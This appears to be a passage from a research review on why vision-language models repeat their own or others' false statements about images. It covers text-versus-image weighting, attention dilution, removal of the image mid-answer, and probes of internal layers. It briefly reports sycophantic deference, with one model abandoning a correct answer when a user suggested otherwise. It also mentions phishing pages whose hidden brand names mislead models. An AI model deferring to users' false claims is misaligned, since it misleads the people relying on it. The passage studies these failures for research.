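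Yu and colleagues argue that reducing each agent's hallucinations can't fully solve the problem, because a single remaining error can still spread. If different agents look at the same image, a later one might catch a mistake that the first would make every time. A model rereading its own answer doesn't have this advantage, and neither does a chain of agents that are all copies of one model.

The researchers measured how much attention the agents paid to the image, mainly using LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE, a test that asks whether given objects are in an image. The average share of attention on the visual tokens fell from 0.165 in the first agent's turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth, a total drop of 62%. It fell most steeply in the middle layers of the network. Attention to the instructions, which include earlier agents' messages, rose by a similar amount, while attention to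 the system prompt and to the agent's own output stayed roughly constant.

Yu and colleagues link this shift to snowballing, but a longer input leaves less attention for the image even if every message is true. The analysis doesn't compare chains that start with a false message to chains that start with a true one. It shows that later agents have more text to rely on, but not how often a particular false claim survives from one agent to the next.

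Their remedy, ViF, sends a small set of visual tokens from agent to agent along with the text and shifts attention towards the image. In a system where agents work one after another, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE from 86.7 to 88.6 and on HallusionBench from 48.0 to 50.6. On CHAIR, where lower is better, the score fell from 52.4 to 51.7. The average gain over eight tests was 3.5% for this model and 3.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Either errors passed on in text caused only a small part of the mistakes, or the extra visual tokens did little to counter them. We can't tell which from these results, because the false messages stayed in the input.

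The LLaVA models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may behave differently. At turn 5 of MM-Snowball, LLaVA-1.5 almost never resisted a repeated falsehood, while Kimi K2.5 usually did. No known study repeats the agent measurements with models as recent as Kimi K2.5. A test could plant one false message at the start of a chain or, for comparison, a true message of the same length, to measure how far the error spreads and whether a stronger model later in the chain corrects it.

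## How much weight text gets against the image

A model that repeats a false sentence from its history may give extra weight to its own text in particular, or it may give any text more weight than an image. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a conversation, so some researchers instead give the model one image, one passage that contradicts the image and one question.

### One passage against one image

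*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much weight ten models give to text against the image, using 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote a matched text that supports the right answer and a corrupted text that supports a wrong one. For a photograph of a pizza topped with green pepper, the corrupted text described broccoli. A third, irrelevant text came from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors.

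The researchers recorded each model's answer from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. Their main measure covers only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ:

text preference ratio = answers that match the text-only answer ÷ (answers that match the text-only answer + answers that match the image-only answer)

A model that always follows the image scores 0%, and one that always follows the text scores 100%. The table gives results with corrupted text for eight of the models.

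| Model | Photographs: accuracy, image alone | Photographs: accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference, photographs | Text preference, documents | Text preference, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% | 3.21% | 29.14% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% | 17.96% | 48.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% | 52.07% | 80.28% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.08% | 25.54% | 82.70% | 47.67% | 77.42% |
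| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% | 37.41% | 70.23% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.65% | 35.23% | 74.05% | 40.51% | 80.20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% | 87.77% | 84.19% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 67.56% | 82.69% | 67.64% |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". It was strongest in the open models and smaller proprietary ones, while Claude Sonnet almost always followed the image except in mathematics. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on photographs, yet the corrupted text lowered its accuracy by 35 points.

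Matched text raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs to 92.32%, but the model followed true and false text almost equally often, with ratios of 86.3% and 85.5%. Irrelevant text left its accuracy unchanged at 79.43%, and an irrelevant exchange likewise did little harm in the dialogue test of Zhong and colleagues. Text has to be relevant to the question before it draws the model away from the image. When Deng and colleagues used a search method to pick Wikipedia passages that resembled the question, the models followed the text more often, although the passages had nothing to do with the image.

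In a more practical test, models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, in which a phishing site can hide another company's name. When such names were inserted, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.44% to 41.44%, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

### Instructions, size and order

Telling a model which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when prompted to focus on the text and 14.2% when prompted to focus on the image. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result when they told models to answer from the image.

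Larger language models followed the text somewhat less. On photographs, the ratio for LLaVA-NeXT fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. On documents, however, the ratio was only five points lower for the largest version than for the smallest.

Phi3.5 also favored text more when it came before the image, for all three kinds of text. Deng and colleagues attribute this to position biases inherited from the model's language component. Text placed first can also shape the visual tokens. Neither effect would explain snowballing, because the model's own answers come after the image.

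Deng and colleagues also offer a theory of where the preference comes from. Vision-language models start from language models, so their training includes far more text-only examples (N) than examples with images (M). The theorem gives an upper limit on the model's expected error for each kind of data. The limit for data with images contains the term

N/(N + M) × ε

where ε is the largest possible gap between the model's errors on the two kinds of data. The limit for text-only data contains M/(N + M) × ε instead. With 99 text-only examples for every one with an image, the image limit includes 99% of ε and the text limit 1%.

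This explains why a model might be worse with images than with text, but an upper limit on error doesn't determine which source the model follows when they conflict. One of the team's own experiments suggests that the ratio of the two kinds of data is not the main cause. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B further on 1,000 examples, some with corrupted text, and its accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.69% to 71.25%. So few examples hardly change the ratio, but they may have been among the first in which the model had to reject a passage. The training also made the model use true text a little less, and its accuracy with matched text fell from 92.32% to 87.56%.

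### Expectations that come from the wording

Text can also pull an answer away from the image without saying anything false. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, had models fill in a missing word in a caption. In one image, women are playing soccer on a beach and men are playing volleyball, and the caption leaves out what some women are playing on the beach. From the caption alone, a model may expect "volleyball".

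The researchers also asked yes/no questions to check what the model could recognise: whether anyone was playing soccer, who was playing which game, and whether the swapped pairings, such as women playing volleyball, were true. They measured the strength of the expectation, or linguistic prior, as

p = P(w) ÷ (P(w) + P(g))

where w is the word the model predicts from the caption without the image, g is the correct word, and P is the probability the model gives each word without the image. At p = 0.99, the model considers its own word 99 times as probable as the correct one.

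Even when a model answered all the yes/no questions correctly, it sometimes filled in the wrong word, slightly more often when the prior was strong. Across five models, accuracy was 92.6% to 98.3% when p was below 0.99 and 89.9% to 95.6% when p was higher. The largest drop was 7.8 points, from one wrong answer in 43 to ten in 99.

Errors were more closely tied to the swapped pairings. Fang and colleagues compared captions where the model kept its wrong text-based word with captions where the image led the model to correct it. In the four models they report, answers about swapped pairings were right for 16% to 30% of the uncorrected captions and 53% to 61% of the corrected ones. So in most of the failures, the model had not fully ruled out the wrong reading of the image, perhaps because those images were harder.

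Slightly different wording could change the answer. A Qwen2.5 model completed "A man holding a … at the dinner table" with "corn", but correctly completed "At the dinner table, a man is holding a …" with "baby". The team built 500 such pairs and notes that they show only that such cases exist, not how often they occur.

A false sentence in a conversation can both make a claim about the image and change which words the model expects next. *VTK-Bench* (2026) tries to separate these two influences by linking candidate answers to different sources. In one question, the model chooses whether an image contains 4, 6 or 8 objects, and its choice indicates whether it relied on the image, on text in the prompt or on prior expectations. An answer that merely fits common sense doesn't reveal its source. If an assistant mentions a bench in a park, the cause may be its earlier false sentence or the fact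 that parks usually have benches.

### A formula for weighing text and image

Deng and colleagues found that models tended to rely on whichever source, text or image, led them to the more confident answer when they had it alone. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, expressed this tendency with an equation borrowed from research on how people combine sight, sound and touch.

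Every question has two candidate answers, a_T (supported by the text) and a_V (supported by the image). The model's preference is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

s = log [P(a_T | text, image, question) ÷ P(a_V | text, image, question)]

The log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when the text's answer is more likely, and negative when the image's answer is more likely. At 1.5, the text's answer has a probability of 82%, counting only those two answers.

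The researchers measured the same quantity three more times: with the question alone, with the text and question, and with the image and question. The log-odds from the question alone is the prior, π₀. Subtracting it from the other two gives the evidence from the text, e_T, and the evidence from the image, e_V, which is normally negative because the image supports the other answer. The equation is

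s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V determine how strongly text evidence and visual evidence affect the final answer. If both are 1, the model combines them by Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. Other values make the model a "biased" observer, and a ratio β_T/β_V below 1 means it gives text evidence less weight than visual evidence.

An example with invented numbers returns to the woman on the phone. The question is whether there is a bench, the false sentence supports "yes" and the photograph supports "no". Suppose the question alone slightly favours "yes" (π₀ = 0.2), the sentence gives evidence of +3 and the photograph −4, and the weights are 0.5 for text and 0.8 for vision. Then

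s = 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 = −1.5

and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 18%. Without the false sentence, the log-odds would be −3.0 and the probability 5%.

### How well the formula predicts

Barua and colleagues tested the equation on 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, using four small open models. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random to make them less reliable, with six levels of each, giving 36 combinations per question. For each model and set of questions, they fitted the two weights by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual log-odds, using only the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the answers to new questions in the other 25 combinations, where both were degraded.

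The table gives R², the share of the variation in log-odds that a prediction accounts for. It compares the equation with two simpler rules.

| Model | Follow only the more confident source | Weigh both sources equally at 1 | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

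The models therefore seem to blend the two sources rather than pick one. Letting the weight on the text depend on the strength of the visual evidence improved R² by at most 0.001. The researchers also tested other kinds of damage by blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be vaguer. For example, they rewrote a passage that named the brand on a pair of skis in steps until it mentioned no brand. Weights from the first experiment predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted to those results, with R² within 0.021 for every model.

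The fitted weights show how a model can follow the text while weighting vision more heavily. For Qwen3.5-4B on photographs, the weights were 0.426 for text and 0.756 for vision. But with undamaged inputs, the average evidence was 6.130 from the text and only −3.012 from the image, and the average prior was −0.152. At these averages the equation gives

0.426 × 6.130 + 0.756 × (−3.012) − 0.152 ≈ 0.18

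which slightly favours the text's answer, at about 55%. With both weights at 1, the probability would be 95%. The model's bias towards vision offsets most of the text's advantage, but not all of it.

The text has this advantage because it states the answer, while the model has to work the answer out from the image. For all four models, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence in each set of questions. The planted descriptions in Zhong and colleagues' test probably have the same advantage, so a model could have a high flip rate there and still give more weight to images than to text.

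The equation also fits the finding in *Which Source Wins?* (2026) that models' relative reliance on text and images reverses between arithmetic problems and questions about charts. That study could not identify a single cause of the reversal, because the two tasks differed in several ways. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested models with retrieved documents and found that when a document contradicted the image, the models almost always copied their wrong answers from the document. Yet two of the four models gave the image more attention when the document was misleading, and a third gave it slightly more.

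The formula predicts only a preference between two fixed answers, not what a model would write freely. When the researchers let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the choices matched the measured preference in 75% to 82% of cases. The models were small, although three larger ones, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

### What repetition could do

Barua and colleagues used a single passage for each question and placed it in the user's message, so applying the equation to snowballing is an inference. A bench that isn't in the image may come up several times in a conversation. If each mention counted as new evidence, the text's contribution would grow while the image's stayed the same. The table continues the invented example, in which the photograph easily outweighs one false sentence. The last two columns assume instead that each mention adds half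 as much evidence as the one before.

| Mentions of the bench | Log-odds, every mention counts fully | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds, each mention counts half as much | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5% | −3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50% | −0.75 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% | −0.375 | 41% |

If every mention of a bench counts fully, three mentions outweigh an image that outweighs one mention. If each mention counts half as much as the last, the probability of answering "yes" never passes 50%, however often the model mentions the bench. An ideal observer would give the repetitions no weight, because repeating "bench" adds no new observation of the image.

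No known study has measured which pattern real models follow. Errors in the CEDI conversations levelled off early, which fits diminishing returns better. But those conversations covered many objects, so the average may not reflect what happened with any single object.

The equation also assumes that text and image are independent sources, which isn't true of the model's own sentences about the image. Suppose the photograph is blurred and its evidence slightly favours a bench (+1 instead of −4). With the same invented weights, the log-odds is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the model answers "yes" 73% of the time. Once it has written that there is a bench, that sentence adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and the probability of "yes" rises to 92%. The increase comes from counting the same misreading twice, with no new evidence from the image. Snowballing and a hard image can therefore both contribute to the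 same error.

### Does it matter who wrote the sentence?

If a model wrongly says there is a bench in an image and later defends the claim, it could be doing so for any of three reasons. It may favour consistency with its own earlier answers. It may defer to the user, if the user has repeated or built on the false claim. Or it may rely on any relevant text, whoever wrote it.

A sentence's weight in the equation could depend on whether it appears as the model's own earlier answer, the user's claim or a caption supplied with the image. The model's own answer would get the largest weight if the model tends to stay consistent with itself, and the user's claim would if the model tends to defer to the user. If the model trusts text in general, all three would get about the same weight. No known study of vision-language models has compared all three versions of the same sentence.

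Existing experiments with images each use only some of these versions. Zhong and colleagues put the false description in the assistant's turn, while Deng and colleagues and Barua and colleagues put theirs in the prompt. Both placements had large effects, so a false sentence doesn't need to be the model's own to mislead it. But the models, questions and warnings differed too much between these experiments to show which position has more influence. *Tone Matters* (2026) cites evidence that misleading questions lead vision-language models to endorse false claims about images, but experiments with such questions can't distinguish deferring to the user from simply using the available text.

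In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), text-only models accepted misinformation more readily from the user than from the assistant's turn, and some tended to disregard a separate assistant turn. If vision-language models behave the same way, they give their own earlier text less weight than the user's, and a tendency to stay consistent with it is unlikely to be the main cause of snowballing. This would fit the CEDI conversation about the parking sign, in which Qwen3-VL-8B gave up a correct answer when the user suggested different hours.

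Deference to the user doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models also follow a false claim when it comes from a source other than the user. To test whether models agree in order to please someone, it also included a condition in which they were told that the user would see the answer and might respond. This made little difference to how much the user's false belief influenced them. Both results support general trust in text as an explanation, although neither test included an image that could contradict the claim.

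A model might also find its own style of writing especially convincing. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this with false passages written by the language model Llama-3.3. The passages reduced Llama-3.3's own scores on three tasks by 0.13, 0.27 and 0.17, and by 0.17, 0.28 and 0.18 after another model paraphrased them. Paraphrasing didn't reduce the harm, so familiar wording wasn't the cause. This doesn't rule out an effect of the assistant label, which marks the text as the model's own.

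*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) notes that showing a model its own earlier answer combines ownership of the answer, the answer itself and an argument for it. To isolate the effect of ownership, the study gives the language model Qwen3.5-27B the same text either as its own turn or as a quotation from someone else. *Who Flips?* (2026) varies the author by having a language model write an argument for a wrong answer, then using that argument to challenge either the same model or a different one.

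Either design would work with images. For the bench, the same false sentence would appear at the same place in the conversation as the assistant's earlier answer, the user's statement or a caption, with a true sentence in each role for comparison. If models give extra weight to their own turns, a system could present earlier answers as quotations from an unverified source, which should reduce snowballing. If models trust all relevant text about equally, relabeling earlier answers would do little, and the system would have to remove or correct the false sentence.

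## How the image's influence changes as the text grows

The experiments with one image and one misleading passage use short texts. In a long answer or conversation, the text keeps growing while the image stays the same size. If the image loses influence as the text grows, a false sentence may become harder to correct.

### The falling share of attention

Most studies of this question start with attention. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues define the visual attention ratio as the share of attention that goes to the visual tokens as the model writes each token. On MSCOCO photographs, the ratio fell steadily through long answers in every model they plotted.

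In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found a similar decline in eight newer open models on reasoning tasks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Attention to the image fell even when they took the highest value from anywhere in the network instead of the average. *RAVE* (2026) shows the same shift in attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and describes it as a gradual move towards self-conditioned generation.

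Some of this decline occurs because attention weights add up to one, so each new token takes a share from the others. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of text-only models, calls this attention dilution. If all tokens have the same score on average, a fixed block of tokens gets a share equal to its length divided by the length of the whole sequence. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, that share is 92% with 50 text tokens (576 ÷ 626) and 37% with 1,000 (576 ÷ 1,576).

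The image's actual share of attention is much lower than its share of the tokens, because visual tokens tend to get lower attention scores than text tokens. Its share of attention also falls by a larger factor as the text grows. If the image gets 20% of the attention when there are 50 text tokens, its 576 visual tokens together weigh as much as 12.5 average text tokens. At the same relative weights, the image's share with 1,000 text tokens is 12.5 ÷ 1,012.5, or about 1.2%.

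| Text tokens | Image's share, equal scores | Image's share, lower visual scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2% |

No score changes between the two rows. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that attention to the image falls to negligible levels as a model reasons, and calls this "visual forgetting". The last column shows that dilution alone could produce such a fall.

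*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) states the effect as a theorem. After t text tokens, the image's share is at most

β ÷ (β + μt)

where β is the largest total weight the visual tokens could have before softmax scales the weights, and μ is the smallest average weight of a text token. The limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, but it is only an upper limit. With equal scores it would still be 37% after 1,000 tokens, more than twice the 16.5% that Yu and colleagues measured in the first turn of their chain of agents. A limit so far above the actual share cannot force the share down.

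Li and colleagues also found that hallucinated words were concentrated late in the answer and among the 30% of tokens with the lowest visual attention ratio. This is weak evidence that low attention causes hallucination, because dilution lowers the ratio at every late position, and objects mentioned late may be false more often for other reasons. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would be a fairer test.

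### Why attention is not influence

Attention to the image is an uncertain measure of its influence, partly because visual information can also reach a token through earlier text. When the model writes "phone", it may store details from the image in that word's vector. A later token can then get those details by attending to "phone", which the measurement counts as attention to text.

Attention can also go to the image without helping. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) found that as a caption grows, attention shifts from the relevant parts of the image to unrelated regions and to a few visual tokens that attract attention whatever the model is describing.

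A model can attend to the right part of an image and still describe it incorrectly. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to find small edits between two versions of a photograph. In some failures, the attention maps covered the edited region but the text described the wrong change. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that maps of a model's internal activity do not establish a direct causal link between input and output. Removing the image tests its influence on the text more directly.

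### Removing the image partway through an answer

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. They used MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and excluded the 30.9% that the model could answer from the question's text alone. For the rest, they let the model reason with the image, then cut its reasoning at one of eight points and had it finish without the image.

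The model scored 43.1 with the image available throughout and 40.9 when the image was removed halfway through. Removing it early could lower the score by about 20%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages.

The small loss does not show that this reliance is excessive. The model wrote the first half of its reasoning with the image available, and may already have noted the lengths and angles it needed to finish without it. The 2.2 points are also a net figure, so removing the image may have spoiled more answers than that while correcting others.

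Sammani and Deligiannis removed all the visual tokens after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. They tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5 and one Molmo2 model, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The table gives the average loss over the eight models, in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy with the image throughout | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
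| WeMath (visual mathematics) | 67.9% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| LogicVista (visual logic puzzles) | 45.6% | 12.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| MMStar (perception and reasoning) | 65.5% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HallusionBench (yes/no questions) | 71.5% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest loss was on LogicVista, where Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 51.56% to 27.90% when the image was removed after 50 tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the models depend much less on the image by about token 200.

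Answer length complicates this conclusion. Removing the image after 200 tokens can't affect an answer that ended after 150. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged only 109 tokens, so the zeros in the last row mostly come from answers that had already ended. The loss from removing the image after 50 tokens is more informative for this benchmark, and it was still under one point.

The paper also reports how much of the prompt each removal saved, averaged over all answers. Answers that had already ended count as zero, so this average is a minimum for the share of answers still in progress. On WeMath, at least 30% of InternVL3.5-4B's answers ran past 200 tokens, yet removing the image at that point lowered the model's score by only 0.75 points, so the image had become largely dispensable for those answers. On LogicVista, at least 28% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers ran past 300 tokens, and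 removing the image that late still lowered the score by four points. So the image can matter hundreds of tokens into an answer, depending on the task and the model.

The two studies removed slightly different things. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image's stored vectors but kept the text's. The model had computed the text's vectors with the image present, so they could still hold visual details that the words don't mention. Sun and colleagues cleared the stored vectors and gave the model its written reasoning as a prompt, so only the words remained. The small loss they found suggests that by the midpoint, the words contained most of the visual information the model would use.

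Sammani and Deligiannis also removed the visual tokens from only the last layers of the network, this time for the whole answer. On WeMath, the average loss was 0.1 points for the last five layers, 4.3 for the last ten and 16.8 for the last fifteen. The very last layers seem to need little direct access to the image at any stage, so low attention to the image in those layers is weak evidence that it didn't influence the answer.

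### Predictions with and without the image

Accuracy shows only whether the final answer changed. *CRoPS* measures visual influence at each token by having the model predict the next token twice from the same text, once with the image and once without. The difference, called visual dependency, is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities:

VD(t) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i with and without the image. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For example, if the model gives "phone" 90% and "book" 10% with the image, and 50% each without it, the distance is 0.32.

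Visual dependency dropped sharply as the models generated more text. The researchers then removed the most-attended text tokens as well as the image, and the distance from the original predictions did not shrink over time. They take this as a sign that late predictions depend on earlier text. But their method limits how many text tokens it keeps, so it deletes more text as the answer grows, which alone would probably keep the distance large.

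Deleting the image also shortens the input. *ReMAP* (2026) avoided this by keeping the same layout and replacing the images with blank ones or with copies whose patches were shuffled. It kept the written reasoning the same and measured how often the replacement changed the model's most probable next token. These changes became less frequent towards the end of the reasoning.

They also note that the measure gives the size of the image's influence, not its direction. Removing the image did not always make the model's own words less probable, so the image may have had no effect on some of those words, or even lowered their probability.

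Chen and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing a word's probability with the full image to its probability with no image. When they uncover an image region by region, the probability can rise and then fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "bench" is 0.2 without the image, rises to 0.9 when a wooden railing appears, and returns to 0.2 once the whole scene is visible. The simple comparison gives a difference of zero, although parts of the image had a strong effect. Chen and colleagues' score instead adds up how far the probability rises above its lowest value at each step. Visual dependency is less affected by this problem because it compares the probabilities of all tokens, but a low value can still hide regions whose effects cancel out.

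### Reasoning length and hallucination

If a growing text weakens the image's influence, models that reason at length should hallucinate more. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used five tests of perception and hallucination to compare eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also gave less attention to the image, and that attention fell further when the researchers made them reason for longer.

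Extra training produced these reasoning models, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and length. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length of reasoning within a model. One method was to add a vector to the model's internal state in each layer:

new state = old state + α × (average state in long reasoning − average state in short reasoning)

Raising α from −0.15 to 0.15 lengthened the reasoning, and accuracy usually rose and then fell. Perception tasks peaked at short or moderate lengths, while mathematical tasks benefited from more reasoning. When the researchers left the reasoning section empty, models did worse on both kinds of task. The drop on perception tasks suggests that not every additional token of a model's own text does harm.

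The drop in accuracy at greater lengths is harder to interpret because changing α alters the model's internal state as well as the amount of text, and either could be the cause. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that all their models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

Poor visual evidence can also make answers longer. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from the last fifteen layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, its answers on HallusionBench grew from an average of 109 tokens to 268, and its accuracy fell from 74.55% to 68.03%. They suggest that the model wrote more to compensate for the missing information. In ordinary use, a blurred photograph might likewise make an answer longer and less accurate, without the length causing the errors.

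Two later papers examine the content of the reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), the hallucination rates of the reasoning and the final answer had a correlation above 0.96, and the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) similarly found that false reasoning made a false answer more likely, and that reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to an answer without them.

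Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would a hard image. The 2026 study of chain-of-thought models found about five times as many hallucinations in steps where the model reasoned by association as in ordinary steps. This suggests that hallucination depends on what a model writes as well as how much.

Newer models don't always perceive less accurately when they think more. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude models with and without extended thinking on questions about worlds whose true state the researchers had specified.

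| Model | Perceptual errors: without thinking, with thinking | Causal errors: without thinking, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8%, 1.1% | 19.7%, 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7%, 1.7% | 20.1%, 25.2% |

A model can answer the perceptual questions by reading the supplied context carefully. The causal questions require it to work out what would happen, and the researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent intermediate steps. These results show that longer reasoning can reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another. They don't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, because finding a fact in a supplied context differs from recognising an object in a photograph.

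### Copied into the text, or unable to correct it

Low visual influence late in an answer could mean that the model has already written down what it needs from the image. This is harmless if the text is true. It could also mean that the image can no longer override the text, which matters when the text is false. Measuring visual dependency can't distinguish between these two explanations while the text is true.

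An invented example with the woman on the phone shows why. The model is about to answer whether there is a bench, and the table gives the probability that it says "no", the correct answer.

| Earlier text and how the model responds | "No" with the image | "No" without the image | Visual dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "She is standing" | 97% | 95% | 0.04 |
| False: "She is sitting on a bench", and the model follows it | 8% | 5% | 0.04 |
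| False: "She is sitting on a bench", and the image corrects it | 90% | 5% | 0.69 |

Dependency on the image is equally low in the harmless case and the harmful one. Only a test with a false sentence can show whether the image can still correct the text. The published curves average over everything a model writes, most of which may be true, and don't compare contexts with and without a false statement, so a falling curve is not evidence of snowballing.

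Snowballing does not require a long text. In a dialogue test by Zhong and colleagues, a short false description did far more harm than an irrelevant reply of similar length, although both would dilute the image's influence about equally.

Some evidence suggests that models don't copy everything they need into the text. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, showing the image again at about four points in the reasoning improved results, as did inserting a prompt such as "I have to look back". The image must still have contained useful information that the model had ignored. This fits the recovery seen in longer conversations when the model is told to look again, although a second copy of the image also reverses some of the dilution.

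The most direct test is to change the image so that text the model has already written becomes false. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers had a model reason about one image, then swapped in another. They kept none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the earlier reasoning and had the model continue. The model processed the whole input again, so it had full access to the new image. Performance still got worse as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning, most sharply in models trained to reason at length.

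This result favours the harmful interpretation. If the models had only stopped needing the image, they should have used it again once it disagreed with the text. But keeping more reasoning also makes the input longer and brings the model closer to a final answer, which could contribute to the fall. To count as snowballing, the fall would have to be larger than with equally long reasoning that is true of the new image. Swapping the image also makes many statements false at once, while an ordinary hallucination may be one wrong object among several correct ones.

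*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a different kind of swap, in a counting task. It keeps the text's stored vectors and replaces only those of the image with vectors from another image that has a different correct count. Two controls test whether the replacement itself disturbs the answer. One puts back vectors computed from the same image, and the other uses an image in which only the colour of an irrelevant object has changed. The text's stored vectors still hold information from the original image, so if a model kept giving the old count, the cause could be either that information or the written words. The full reprocessing in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* leaves only the words as a possible cause.

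## Which parts of the network settle a conflict

Swapping an image's stored vectors shows whether the image still affects an answer, but not which parts of the network let a false sentence influence the answer or prevent it from doing so. To find those parts, researchers give models conflicting inputs and measure or change what happens in individual layers.

Each layer of a language model has two components, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens through several parallel heads, each with its own queries and keys. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to each token's vector, which passes on to the next layer.

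A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact, such as the object in the image, from a token's vector. If it succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into logits, to an earlier component's output to show which words that component makes more likely. To test whether a component matters, researchers multiply its output by a constant or remove it. They can also copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching.

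*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three runs. The first is normal. The second adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. The third keeps the noise but restores one component to its normal output. The effect of that component is

indirect effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an incorrect one. If Δ is 4 in the normal run, 0 with noise and 1 after the restoration (invented numbers), the component carries a quarter of the difference that the image makes.

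### A caption that contradicts the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four seven-billion-parameter models to report either what the caption said or what the image showed. Almost every model did worse than when it had only the relevant source, but which source was harder to report varied. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were worse at reporting the caption than the image. Qwen2.5-VL did well on most of the image collections, but when asked about images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it often gave the caption's answer.

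After the early layers, probes could recover both the image's object and the caption's object from the models' vectors with high accuracy, whichever one the question asked about. Another probe could detect whether the two sources agreed, and its accuracy approached 100% in the final layers. So a model that answers from the wrong source may still encode the right information. Likewise, when a model repeats its own false sentence about a bench, the contradiction with the image may still be detectable in its vectors.

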